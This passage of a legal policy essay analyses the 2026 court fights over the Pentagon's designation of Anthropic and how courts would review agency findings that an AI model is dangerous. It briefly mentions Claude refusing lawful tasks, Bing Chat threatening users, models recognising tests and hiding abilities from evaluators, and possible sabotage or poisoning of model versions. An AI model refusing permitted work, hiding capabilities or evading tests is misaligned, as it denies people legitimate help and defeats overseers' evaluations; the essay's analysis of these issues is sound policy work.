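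The government asked the judge to send the designation back without cancelling it, but she cancelled it because the errors were substantive and her temporary order had already blocked the designation for five months without any demonstrated harm.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer had supported the government in the appeals court. His objection has some merit, since a commander may need to know in advance that a tool will work. But it supports choosing another supplier, which Lin left the Pentagon free to do.

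### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that using Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 act. The majority called for "more deference" on national security assessments, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in the case.

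The majority's reading of the statute may have mattered more than its deference. It took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. Neither required a bad motive, because the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", so the Pentagon did not need evidence of planned sabotage. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the rest of the case was mostly about whether those restrictions could interfere with military work.

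Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. Based partly on its legislative history, she read it as a law against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable is certain to count as manipulating its product. She did not need to decide whether the Pentagon was right about how Claude might behave.

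Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs in the definition, which supports the majority's reading. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, so Henderson had reason to read it as referring to similar conduct. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

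The two rulings therefore conflict less over the evidence of risk than they first appear to. The Pentagon had some evidence that Claude might refuse a lawful task, but very little that Anthropic would secretly sabotage it. The first kind of evidence was enough under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 act, but Lin required the second kind under the 2010 law. The courts also disagreed about retaliation and fair process, and the laws' different definitions don't explain those disagreements.

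The D.C. Circuit's decision may be more vulnerable on process. In a 2026 case about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company, the same court required officials to disclose their unclassified evidence and hear from the company first unless they could show a particular need for urgency. Anthropic did not receive the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration until about June 4, three months after the exclusion. The 2018 act allows urgent action before notice, but Lin had found no urgency in the record she reviewed.

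On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018.

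The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act while the case continued. As the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. The exclusion therefore remained in force even after Lin cancelled the other designation.

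### What happened to the technical claims

The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle. In a sworn statement on March 17, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, answered that this was impossible. He said that once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or turn it off. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it first. The government submitted nothing to rebut this. In his next statement, a week later, Michael dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that access to the running model was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

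A strict rule limiting Judge Lin to the administrative record might have excluded Ramasamy's explanation. The record contained nothing about how Claude worked, and Anthropic had learned the basis for the designation only after it sued. Lin considered his statement as background, a recognized exception to the rule, but said her conclusion did not depend on it.

The Pentagon's remaining fear was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. The government could have made a better scientific argument, that models can sometimes recognize a test, so testing before deployment might miss a hidden fault. But it submitted no evidence that its testing would fail, and it did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found any tampering. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the only difference was its distrust of Anthropic.

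The judges in Washington took the general unpredictability of AI more seriously. At the May hearing, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That argument alone would justify excluding every large language model. The majority's opinion is stronger because it also cites restrictions and refusals specific to Claude.

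The refusals at the health agency are weak evidence about the military's version of Claude. The agency used the commercial model, while the Pentagon had Claude Gov, which Anthropic made for national security users and supplied on looser terms. The Pentagon already tests new versions with prompts that imitate real tasks, so it could have measured how often Claude Gov refused lawful military requests. It did not discuss those tests in the record it gave the California court.

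## Would a finding that a model is dangerous survive in court?

Neither of the 2026 disputes with Anthropic led to a ruling on whether a model was dangerous. American courts do not seem to have reviewed an official finding about a model's dangerous capabilities yet, but existing case law suggests they would probably uphold one that the agency had explained well, even if test results conflicted. The agency would be most vulnerable to challenge on the meaning of the statute and its treatment of competing models, where scientific expertise helps it least.

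### The hypothetical case

Suppose Congress passes a law letting an agency restrict any model that "materially increases" the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. The agency bears the burden of proof and must use the best available science and give written reasons. Developers can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act.

This example uses the model from the earlier invented case. It took over three of ten networks in the agency's test, where it had added hacking tools, and none in the developer's test, where it did not. An outside evaluator has now tested it on 12 defended networks. The model took over one and got partway into four others before time ran out, and the evaluator would not say whether more time would have made a difference.

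All but one of the agency's scientists think the model meets the legal test. The dissenter thinks the tools account for most of the model's performance. A rival company sells a model with similar benchmark scores, and the agency has taken no action against it. The agency limits the first model to approved customers, and its developer sues.

### Which parts get deference

The agency's lawyers would start with *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once sealed in an underground salt bed, would never leak. It admitted that water might get in, for example after a meteor strike, and it called the evidence for a suitable site only "tentative but favorable". An appeals court struck down the assumption because it kept the boards from considering this uncertainty in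 any licensing decision.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, 8–0. Justice O'Connor wrote that the commission was making predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science", and that a court reviewing such predictions, as opposed to simple findings of fact, must generally be "at its most deferential". In the hypothetical case, whether the model took over three networks is a simple question of fact, but the agency should get the most deference on whether real attackers could do the same with it, because that is a prediction.

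*Baltimore Gas* is weaker support than that language suggests. O'Connor also relied on the assumption's limited purpose and on other figures in the same table that deliberately overstated the releases. Nobody in the case seriously disputed that a leak-free repository was the most likely outcome. An AI agency, by contrast, would use its prediction as the main reason for restricting a product, and the developer would challenge that prediction directly. A court's approval also doesn't make a prediction right. More than forty years later, the United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from its power plants.

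The agency would also cite *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. Officials had written a 3,600-page environmental report but had not fully analyzed the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the railway's approval. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges not to "micromanage" agency choices that fall "within a broad zone of reasonableness".

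Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) says that the Court may have clarified the standards of review, modified them or announced new ones. Much of the Court's reasoning depends on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to write a report but doesn't tell them what to decide. The Court contrasted that act with laws such as the Clean Air Act, which do limit the final decision. The hypothetical AI statute also limits the final decision, because the agency may not restrict a model without finding a material increase in risk.

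The developer would point to a footnote in which the Supreme Court said that a company refused a permit can still argue that officials gave environmental harm too much weight. The developer's position is much closer to that company's than to the railway opponents'. The agency could still cite the more general part of the opinion, which describes strong deference to scientific and predictive judgments as "black-letter" administrative law.

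Courts give agencies no such deference on what a statute means. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, they accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Glicksman finds it striking that a Court so suspicious of agencies then embraced sweeping deference in the railway case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The two rulings are compatible if judges can separate law from fact. In *Seven County*, the Court said that judges decide what the word "detailed" means, while officials mostly decide which details a particular report needs.

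That separation can be difficult. In her *Loper Bright* dissent, Justice Kagan gave an example from the Endangered Species Act, which protects a "distinct population segment" of a species. She asked whether western gray squirrels in Washington State are "distinct" because they live apart from the others. The answer depends partly on what "distinct" means and partly on facts about the squirrels. A court would have the same difficulty with the word "materially."

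### An unexplained threshold

The developer could argue that its model adds no risk because a rival's model is already on the market. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 2 percent if neither model is on sale, and 3 percent if either or both are, because an attacker needs only one. The rival could then make the same argument about its own model. If "increases" means adding to the risk that already exists with the other model on sale, the agency could not restrict either model individually, although together they raise the risk by half.

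The agency would answer that Congress meant a comparison with a world without such models. That reading seems more sensible, since the developer's would protect any dangerous product that had a close competitor. But this is a question of law, so a judge would decide it without deferring to the agency, and the developer's reading may be its best argument. Congress could prevent the dispute by specifying the comparison in the statute.

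Congress could also tell the agency to define the term. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that a regulatory definition can draw on an agency's expertise and is easier to update, while a statutory definition is harder to challenge in court. The two can be combined, much as President Biden's 2023 order on AI described dangerous models in general terms and told the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions and keep them up to date. *Loper Bright* allows this kind of delegation. If a statute expressly gives an agency the power to define a term, the court checks that the agency stayed within that power and used it reasonably.

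Even after the meaning of "dangerous" is settled, the agency has to defend its threshold. Suppose the threshold is taking over at least 25 percent of the test networks. It would probably survive in court if the agency had set it before the test and could show, for instance, that professional teams succeed about as often in the same time. The agency could then argue that the model gives amateurs the abilities of professionals. If the model takes over three of ten networks, the result is so close to the threshold that the agency should also discuss sampling error in its decision.

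A court would probably reject the 25 percent threshold if the decision stated only that the model had exceeded it. The threshold would also be vulnerable if emails showed that officials had picked it after seeing the result. Even a judge who could not choose between 20 and 30 percent can tell whether officials had a reason for choosing 25.

### Contrary evidence

The conflict between the tests is less of a problem for the agency because, as the flycatcher case showed, an agency may prefer one respectable study to another if it explains why. It could fairly say that the outside evaluator's result is consistent with either view. To prefer its own test to the developer's, it would need evidence that attackers can get similar hacking tools, such as a list of tools that anyone can download.

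If the decision didn't address whether attackers can get the tools, even a deferential judge might send it back. Mondaq's *How Much Deference to Agency NEPA Decisions After Seven County* describes a later case in which a district court threw out a Forest Service plan because the Service had made findings about how protective the plan was before deciding where temporary roads would go. The commentator doubts that the ruling will survive an appeal, because judges can disagree about which issues are details. Attackers' access to the tools is hardly a detail, though, since the whole finding depends on it.

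The dissenting scientist could even help the agency. Two members of the nuclear commission were unhappy with the no-leak assumption, but they stressed that its purpose was limited and that the rest of the table was cautious. The Supreme Court treated their separate views as significant support for the decision. An AI agency could likewise include the dissent in its file, test the model again with fewer tools and report how much the score fell.

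Leaving the dissent out would be much riskier. Brandon describes a decision about endangered fish in California's Yuba River in which the marine service left climate change out of its file, even though its own scientists had recently published a paper on the subject. The service then argued in court that the paper was not a relevant part of the best available science. If an agency leaves out its own scientists' work, a judge has good reason to wonder what else is missing.

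An error does not necessarily invalidate an agency's whole finding. Courts disregard errors that made no difference, although they are cautious about guessing what the agency would have done otherwise. In 2025 the Supreme Court rejected an appeals court's view that an error is harmless only if the law would have required the same decision anyway. When many findings support a decision and only one is unsound, sending the case back to the agency may be pointless. The agency should therefore state in its decision whether it would reach the same conclusion without a disputed test.

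### The rival model

Courts expect agencies to treat similar cases alike or explain why they did not. In *Melody Music v. FCC* (1965), the Federal Communications Commission had refused to renew a Florida radio station's license because its owners had taken part in rigging television quiz shows, but had renewed the licenses of NBC, which had broadcast rigged shows. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the commission had not explained why it treated the two differently.

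Several explanations would probably be good enough in the hypothetical case. The agency might have run the same test on the rival's model and seen it fail on all ten networks, or the rival might already restrict hacking features to verified customers. An agency can't test every model at once, so it might also say that the rival's test begins next month and explain why it tested the other model first. A court would be less likely to accept that explanation if the test didn't begin on time.

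The agency would find it hard to defend restricting one model if its file didn't address the rival model, or if the file showed that the rival did just as well. The developer could then argue that the stated danger was not the real reason for the restriction, as Anthropic's supporters suspected in June when the government did not restrict competing models. But winning on this ground may not help the developer much, because the agency could end the unequal treatment by restricting both models.

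### Secret methods

A judge can't review a finding that a model is dangerous if the agency won't describe the test behind it. In *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a case about dust from cement plants, the D.C. Circuit held that an agency should not base rules on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows. A company has at least as good a claim to see the evidence when an order applies to it alone.

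The deference in *Baltimore Gas* also came after extensive disclosure. The commission had published its reasons, and its table cited public staff reports that discussed the uncertainties at greater length. An agency that has published only a score would have a weak claim to the same deference.

The agency's finding would have a good chance of surviving in court if the public record described the kinds of networks tested, the time allowed, the type of tools used and the result on each network. The agency wouldn't have to publish details that would teach people how to hack. It could give the full tasks and logs to the judge under seal and to outside experts who work for the developer and have agreed to keep them secret. If it gave the developer only a sentence saying that classified testing had shown a danger, the finding would probably fail under this statute. It might survive under a law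 that expressly allowed the agency to withhold its evidence, but the developer would then probably argue that the process was unconstitutionally unfair.

### The "gold standard science" order

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It asks federal agencies for science that is, among other things, reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, and subject to unbiased peer review. Agencies should also treat negative results as useful findings. They must publish the data and models behind influential findings as far as the rules on national security and confidential business information allow.

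Under the order, agencies are also to weigh the evidence as a whole. They should rely on highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions only where the law requires it or the assumptions are otherwise relevant. The preamble criticizes the marine service for its worst-case approach in the lobster case.

For the AI agency, this would mean reporting the margin of error, properly considering the developer's negative result, and having a second team repeat the test. The national security exception would cover the hacking tasks themselves but probably not the sample size of only ten networks.

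The White House science office issued guidance on the order in June 2025, and agencies released plans for carrying it out that August. The order appears to remain in force, although a later president could revoke it. Many scientists object that it lets a political appointee judge alleged violations, which could help officials discredit research they dislike.

The developer could not sue just because the agency had violated the order, which states that it creates no enforceable rights. But the developer could argue that the agency had ignored its own published policy without explanation. The order also can't override a statute. If Congress requires the best available science and nobody has yet repeated the only good test, the agency has to consider that test and acknowledge that it hasn't been repeated.

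### A changed standard

Suppose the developer tested its model "under conditions of ordinary use", as the agency's guidance had advised, and the agency then dismissed the test because it didn't include hacking tools. The closest precedent is *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), a case about flavored e-cigarettes.

The law required the Food and Drug Administration to reject a new tobacco product unless the maker showed that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency had told makers that they did not necessarily need randomized trials or long-term studies of users. Two companies sent reviews of the scientific literature instead, and one added a survey of customers. The agency rejected their dessert, candy and fruit flavors because the companies had no robust evidence that these had benefits over tobacco-flavored products. An internal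 memo had called the lack of a trial or long-term study a "fatal flaw", but the agency replaced that memo and said it had not relied on it.

The full appeals court saw this as a surprise switch, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The Supreme Court asks whether an agency has changed its policy and, if so, whether it acknowledged the change, gave good reasons, and considered whether people had seriously relied on the old policy. Here the Court found no real change in the demand for evidence, because the guidance had always called for rigorous science and had never committed the agency to accepting any particular kind of evidence.

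The companies had more success over their plans for keeping the products away from children. The agency had described these plans as "critical", then did not review them "for the sake of efficiency". It no longer disputed that this was an error, and the Court sent the case back for a decision on whether the error had mattered.

Under this test, the AI agency would probably win if its guidance had called ordinary-use tests "helpful". If it had called them "sufficient", the decision would have to acknowledge and justify the change, perhaps by pointing out that strong hacking tools had since become free to download. The agency would probably lose if it insisted that nothing had changed. Giving the developer two weeks to run its test again would make the decision much less likely to be overturned. The Court only assumed that these rules apply to nonbinding guidance, so the agency might argue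 that they do not.

The ruling has the awkward side effect of making vague guidance safer for an agency than clear guidance. It is also limited because the e-cigarette makers had to prove their case, so weaknesses in their evidence were enough to defeat them. In the hypothetical case, the agency has the burden of proof and can't restrict the model merely by finding fault with the developer's test.

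### An updated model

Suppose the developer releases an update ten days after the agency's test and says the new version refuses nearly all hacking requests. If the agency has not decided yet, it has to address the update in its decision. A short retest would be best. The agency might also be able to simply explain that the underlying weights are the same and that testers got around the new filter in an afternoon. A decision that applied the old result to the new version without comment would probably fail.

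An update released after the decision will normally be outside the administrative record, so the developer would have to ask the agency to reconsider, and sue again if the agency refused without a good reason.

In *Baltimore Gas*, the Court approved a more efficient approach. The nuclear commission had settled the waste question for all plants with a single rule, which saved effort and kept decisions consistent. An AI agency could similarly adopt a general rule, after public comment, that a finding covers later versions built on the same weights until a retest shows otherwise. That would stop a developer from escaping a restriction with a trivial update. The analogy is imperfect because one update may change a model much more than another, whereas waste from different plants ends up in the same place. The agency would therefore need to guarantee a quick retest, and the rule should not cover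 a successor trained from scratch.

### Where the comparison with species is weakest

The wildlife cases support many of these predictions, but AI models differ from species in ways that could make the same legal rules work badly. Better procedures can help with some of these differences, but Congress or the agency has to adopt them in advance. Judges usually can't add them, because the Supreme Court held in an earlier round of the nuclear waste dispute that courts generally may not impose procedures beyond those in the statutes.

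The first problem is that the developer holds most of the evidence. A law can largely fix this by requiring the developer to give the agency access to the model and to its own test logs, including logs of tests it abandoned. The law can also let the agency draw an unfavorable conclusion if the developer refuses.

Access alone would not make the file balanced. Brandon explains that when wildlife officials review a federal project, only the agency proposing it and any private applicant can comment on the draft opinion, so they can fill the file with material that supports them and threaten to sue over the rest. He argues that applicants rarely need to sue, because the threat is enough. An AI developer would have the same advantage if nobody else could examine its model. The agency reviewing the model could reduce this advantage by giving independent evaluators the same access and the same chance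 to comment on a draft.

Procedure helps less with the speed of change. The agency can move quickly if its findings expire after a few months, like an emergency listing, and if it retests before renewing them. Courts are slower. The government approved the Utah railway in December 2021, and the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025. The e-cigarette case took about as long, and the nuclear waste rule took nine years from its first version. A model restricted today would be obsolete before a case that long ended. Congress could send cases straight to an appeals court with a deadline, but for many models the most important ruling would be the early one on whether to suspend the restriction during the case. A judge would have to make that ruling within weeks, based on a technical file that few people had read.

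Outsiders may also be unable to repeat the agency's test. Biologists could argue about the flycatcher because much of the data was available to both sides. To repeat a test on a model, someone has to keep a frozen copy of the exact version the agency tested, since the company may have replaced it on its servers. A second laboratory could then test the copy on new networks. This would catch bugs and lucky runs, but if both laboratories used the same methods, they might both miss an ability that the model was hiding. It also depends on having a second laboratory that doesn't need the developer's goodwill.

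Publishing the methods used to test a model can itself be dangerous. Courts can handle this fairly well by sealing the evidence and showing it only to vetted experts, but most scientists then can't check it for mistakes. Security researchers often publish a software flaw after the maker has fixed it, and an agency could similarly release old test tasks once they were no longer useful to attackers or to its own testers. That would at least let the public check past decisions.

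The lack of a long-established expert agency is the hardest difference to fix. Judges defer to an agency's scientific predictions because they assume it knows more than they do. The law doesn't formally give a new agency less deference than an old one, but a judge may be slower to trust an agency with no track record. A new agency could borrow specialists from the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It could also publish predictions of what each model will do and later report how accurate they were. That would eventually build a track record, but not in time for the first few lawsuits.

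Congress might also want to protect the new agency from political pressure, but it can no longer do so in the usual way, by restricting the president's power to fire the agency's leaders. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed such restrictions for the heads of independent commissions (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2026, *Summer 2026 Update*). The wildlife services never had that protection, and courts defer to them anyway. But the lynx and walrus cases show why it would help to require the AI agency's scientists to publish their assessment before its head makes the decision. The head could still overrule them, but would have to explain why in writing, and a judge could compare that explanation with the scientists' assessment.

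## Which standard of evidence suits which decision?

A court can check whether an agency followed its statute, but the legislature has to decide how much evidence the statute requires. The right amount depends mostly on whether it would be worse to restrict a harmless model or to leave a dangerous one on the market. An unnecessary order to test a model does much less damage than an unnecessary order to withdraw it, so a testing order should require less evidence.

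### What each mistake costs

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, F the loss from wrongly restricting it, and M the loss from missing a real danger. If the agency restricts the model, the expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, the expected loss is p × M. Restricting the model has the lower expected loss when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M).

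If missing a danger would do 99 times as much harm as a wrongful restriction, the agency should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1 percent. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent, which is the preponderance standard. A standard of 75 percent makes sense only if a wrongful restriction does three times as much harm as a missed danger.

F includes the developer's lost sales and the harm to hospitals, banks and security teams that may depend on the model. M should include only the harm that the restriction would prevent. If attackers could do 90 percent of the same damage with a rival's model, M falls from 99 times F to 9.9 times F, and the threshold rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent.

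The main problem with this rule is that people disagree enormously about M. Suppose a wrongful restriction would cost $1 billion. An official who thinks a missed danger would cost $2 billion should restrict the model if the probability of danger is above 33 percent. A second official, who has a pandemic in mind and puts the cost at $1 trillion, should restrict it above 0.1 percent. They could agree that the probability is 10 percent and still disagree about what to do, and no further test of the model would help. The second official would also restrict nearly every capable model, because no existing test can make anyone 99.9 percent sure that a model is harmless.

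Officials who could choose M could therefore justify almost any decision. It seems better for the legislature to choose M once, when it defines the danger, and to leave officials to find the facts. The Supreme Court did something similar in the Benzene case, where it required the agency to prove a significant risk but not the harm itself.

### A high bar for the government

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2026 that giving officials the power to decide when a model is safe enough to release would probably lead to political favoritism, legal uncertainty and regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. It considers the risk of retaliation especially high for AI, because people use models to write and create things a government may dislike. A demanding standard of proof is one protection against retaliation, because a hostile official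 would find it harder to prove something against a company than to suspect it.

The June controls on Anthropic's models are the best evidence for this view. According to Cato, the government justified them with "verbal evidence" and no report of an expert evaluation. The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, points out that all software has flaws that need patching. If one newly discovered bypass is enough to withdraw a model, officials could withdraw any model at almost any time. R Street also expects foreign customers to look for other suppliers if Washington can cut them off without giving reasons.

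But a higher standard of proof would have made little difference in June, because Commerce acted under a law that exempts its decisions from ordinary court review, and a standard does little to restrain an agency if no court can enforce it. Published reasons, the same test for rival models and a right of appeal would have helped more. Cato itself asks for most of these. It considers approval like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deeply flawed, but thinks the informal system is worse in some ways and wants Congress to replace it with a law that sets clear limits.

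A high standard of evidence can also stop an agency from acting on a danger that nobody seriously disputes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent about ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, a proven cause of cancer. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would fail. It took the EPA until 2024 to ban the last type of asbestos still being imported.

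### When demands for evidence cause delay

In 2024, seventeen researchers wrote that policymakers should pursue "highly committal" AI policy only for risks that meet a high evidentiary standard. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied that requiring such a standard can make the evidence harder to get.

They argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, and many have taken money from the companies concerned. A clean record is also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986.

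A regulator that waits for proof may be waiting for documents that companies have deliberately avoided writing. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help an opponent in court. A company that follows this advice has fewer documents to give a regulator.

Some writers compare today's calls for evidence about AI with earlier ones. A doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. These examples show that industries can exploit demands for evidence, but not that everyone who makes such a demand is stalling. The tobacco comparison is also a bit unfair, because by 1965 the US surgeon general had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas the largest laboratory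 trial of AI and biology produced ambiguous results.

Casper and colleagues' distinction between substantive and process rules is more useful. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak science can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. F is small for process rules, since a company that registers a harmless model loses only some time on paperwork.

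As of a February 2025 comparison of governments, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 policies and the United States one. Several US states have since adopted others.

One objection to process rules is that the information they produce will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence is supposed to work. That answer is good for reporting duties but weaker for tests that must finish before release. A test that delays a model for six months is formally a process rule, but it sets the developer back as much as a six-month ban would. Process rules therefore need time limits to keep the burden on developers low.

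### Forecasts as evidence

Governor Newsom called for "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, in September 2024. He then asked three academics to lead a study of what the state should do. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

Proponents of a broad standard of evidence would count systematic predictions, simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies, as well as harm that has already happened. They argue that medicine can insist on randomized trials because its science is mature, while the science of AI evaluation is not. An agency that must act before the first catastrophe cannot cite past ones, and American courts have accepted forecasts in similar circumstances, as when they upheld the polar bear's listing as a threatened species.

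A critic could object that a broad definition of evidence lets in guesswork, and that "best available" means little if the developer decides what is available. Bommasani and colleagues address the developer's control over evidence by recommending public disclosure, outside evaluation and reports of harm after release. They don't argue for or against any particular law, so a legislature still has to decide how probable a danger must be before officials may restrict a model.

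Bommasani was also first author on the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticize. His California report recommends "evidence-generating policy", which is close to what these critics want. The two sides seem to agree that governments should require more information now. They still disagree, mostly about how much proof a government needs before it restricts a model.

### Making the developer prove safety

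A third position puts the burden of proof on the company. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that nobody be allowed to sell a top model until a regulator has approved it based on tests showing that it is safe. Most of the procedure is borrowed from how new aircraft are certified. The regulator would first authorize the training, then agree with the company on a list of requirements and an experiment for each one. The company would run the experiments once the model was trained.

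Drug regulation shows why requiring evidence of safety in advance appeals to people. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibacterial medicine after testing only its flavor, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required drugmakers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it gives the developer a reason to fill gaps in the evidence, which would work in its favor if the agency bore the burden. The developer is also well placed to fill them, because it knows its model better than anyone and can test it most cheaply.

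A developer may be unable to fill the gaps. An ordinary toxicity test would have detected the poison in 1937, but no equivalent test covers everything a general-purpose model might do. *Certified Safe* lists, among the main challenges, drawing up a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments to check them. Until someone solves these problems, approval will depend largely on how much doubt the regulator will tolerate, which gives the regulator the kind of discretion Cato fears. Anthropic had a similar problem when it bore the burden of proof under its own policy and could no longer rule out danger in biology.

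A law can require developers to supply evidence about a model without requiring them to prove that it is safe in every respect. This achieves much of the benefit of shifting the burden of proof to developers, because a developer that has to run specified tests and hand over the logs gains nothing by staying ignorant, even if the agency still has to prove the danger.

The burden of proof can also change when a product goes on sale. Since 2016, the US Toxic Substances Control Act has generally barred companies from making a new chemical until the EPA has reviewed it. If the information is insufficient, the EPA must restrict the chemical in the meantime. To restrict a chemical already on the market, the agency must find that it presents an unreasonable risk.

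The case for putting the burden of proof on the developer is strongest for a model whose weights anyone will be able to download, because the company can't recall it or add safeguards later. If a model stays on the company's own servers, the agency can correct a mistaken approval, so M is smaller.

### Amodei's proposal

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published two days before the June letter, Amodei (2026) complains that AI is advancing far faster than political institutions can respond, and calls for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. He wants the third-party testing behind such decisions to be compulsory, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Anthropic had supported state disclosure laws, but it said in a company summary, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that transparency alone was no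 longer enough.

Under one option in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), an agency could act on only four grounds. Three are failures by the developer: not publishing the required reports, using an evaluator who was not independent or qualified, or giving the evaluator too little time or access. The fourth is a finding, in the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation, of a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards. The agency could not act on its own view of the risk, and it might have to ask a court to impose any remedy.

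This would protect strongly against political abuse, but it goes too far in one respect. In the invented case, the agency's own finding that the model took over three of ten networks would not count unless the developer or an evaluator adopted it. If the developer and a qualified evaluator with enough access both concluded that the model was safe, the agency could not act.

The choice of evaluator would therefore matter a great deal. Anthropic recognizes that companies may shop around for a lenient one, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the top-rated ones in high-stakes cases. Such a rule would probably have to be compulsory to work. Anthropic has an interest in limiting an agency that would regulate it, although the same limits would protect its competitors.

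### Other reform proposals

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed keeping the classified tests under Executive Order 14409 but bringing in federally funded research centers as outside assessors, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and because their contracts limit outside work, they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

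These centers would be independent of developers but less so of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already pays for much of their work. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic was, might not consider them neutral. They could still catch technical errors that the NSA missed, which is better than having nobody check.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) asks what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal and what the public will be told. She doesn't say what the standard of evidence should be, but she wants officials to publish it even if the tests stay classified. She notes that export rules for encryption have long worked in a similar way, with public limits on key length and secret methods of assessment.

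Under her proposal, a review could end only in release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. Officials would have to give written reasons each time. If they missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

A default like that works as a burden of proof, because it determines who loses when the agency has not reached a conclusion. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962 after another drug disaster. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same issue about a proposed framework that would require the Commerce Department's AI testing center to evaluate models before release. Developers could release their models if the center ran out of time, so the requirement's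 strength would depend on the center's staffing. The paper adds that because there are only about five leading developers, the government might be able to do the assessments itself faster than a new industry of private assessors could.

Allowing release by default seems right when the agency simply misses its deadline. But the deadline should be paused while a developer is withholding test logs, or developers could obtain release by stalling. A short automatic extension would be easier to justify for a model with downloadable weights, since its release can't be undone.

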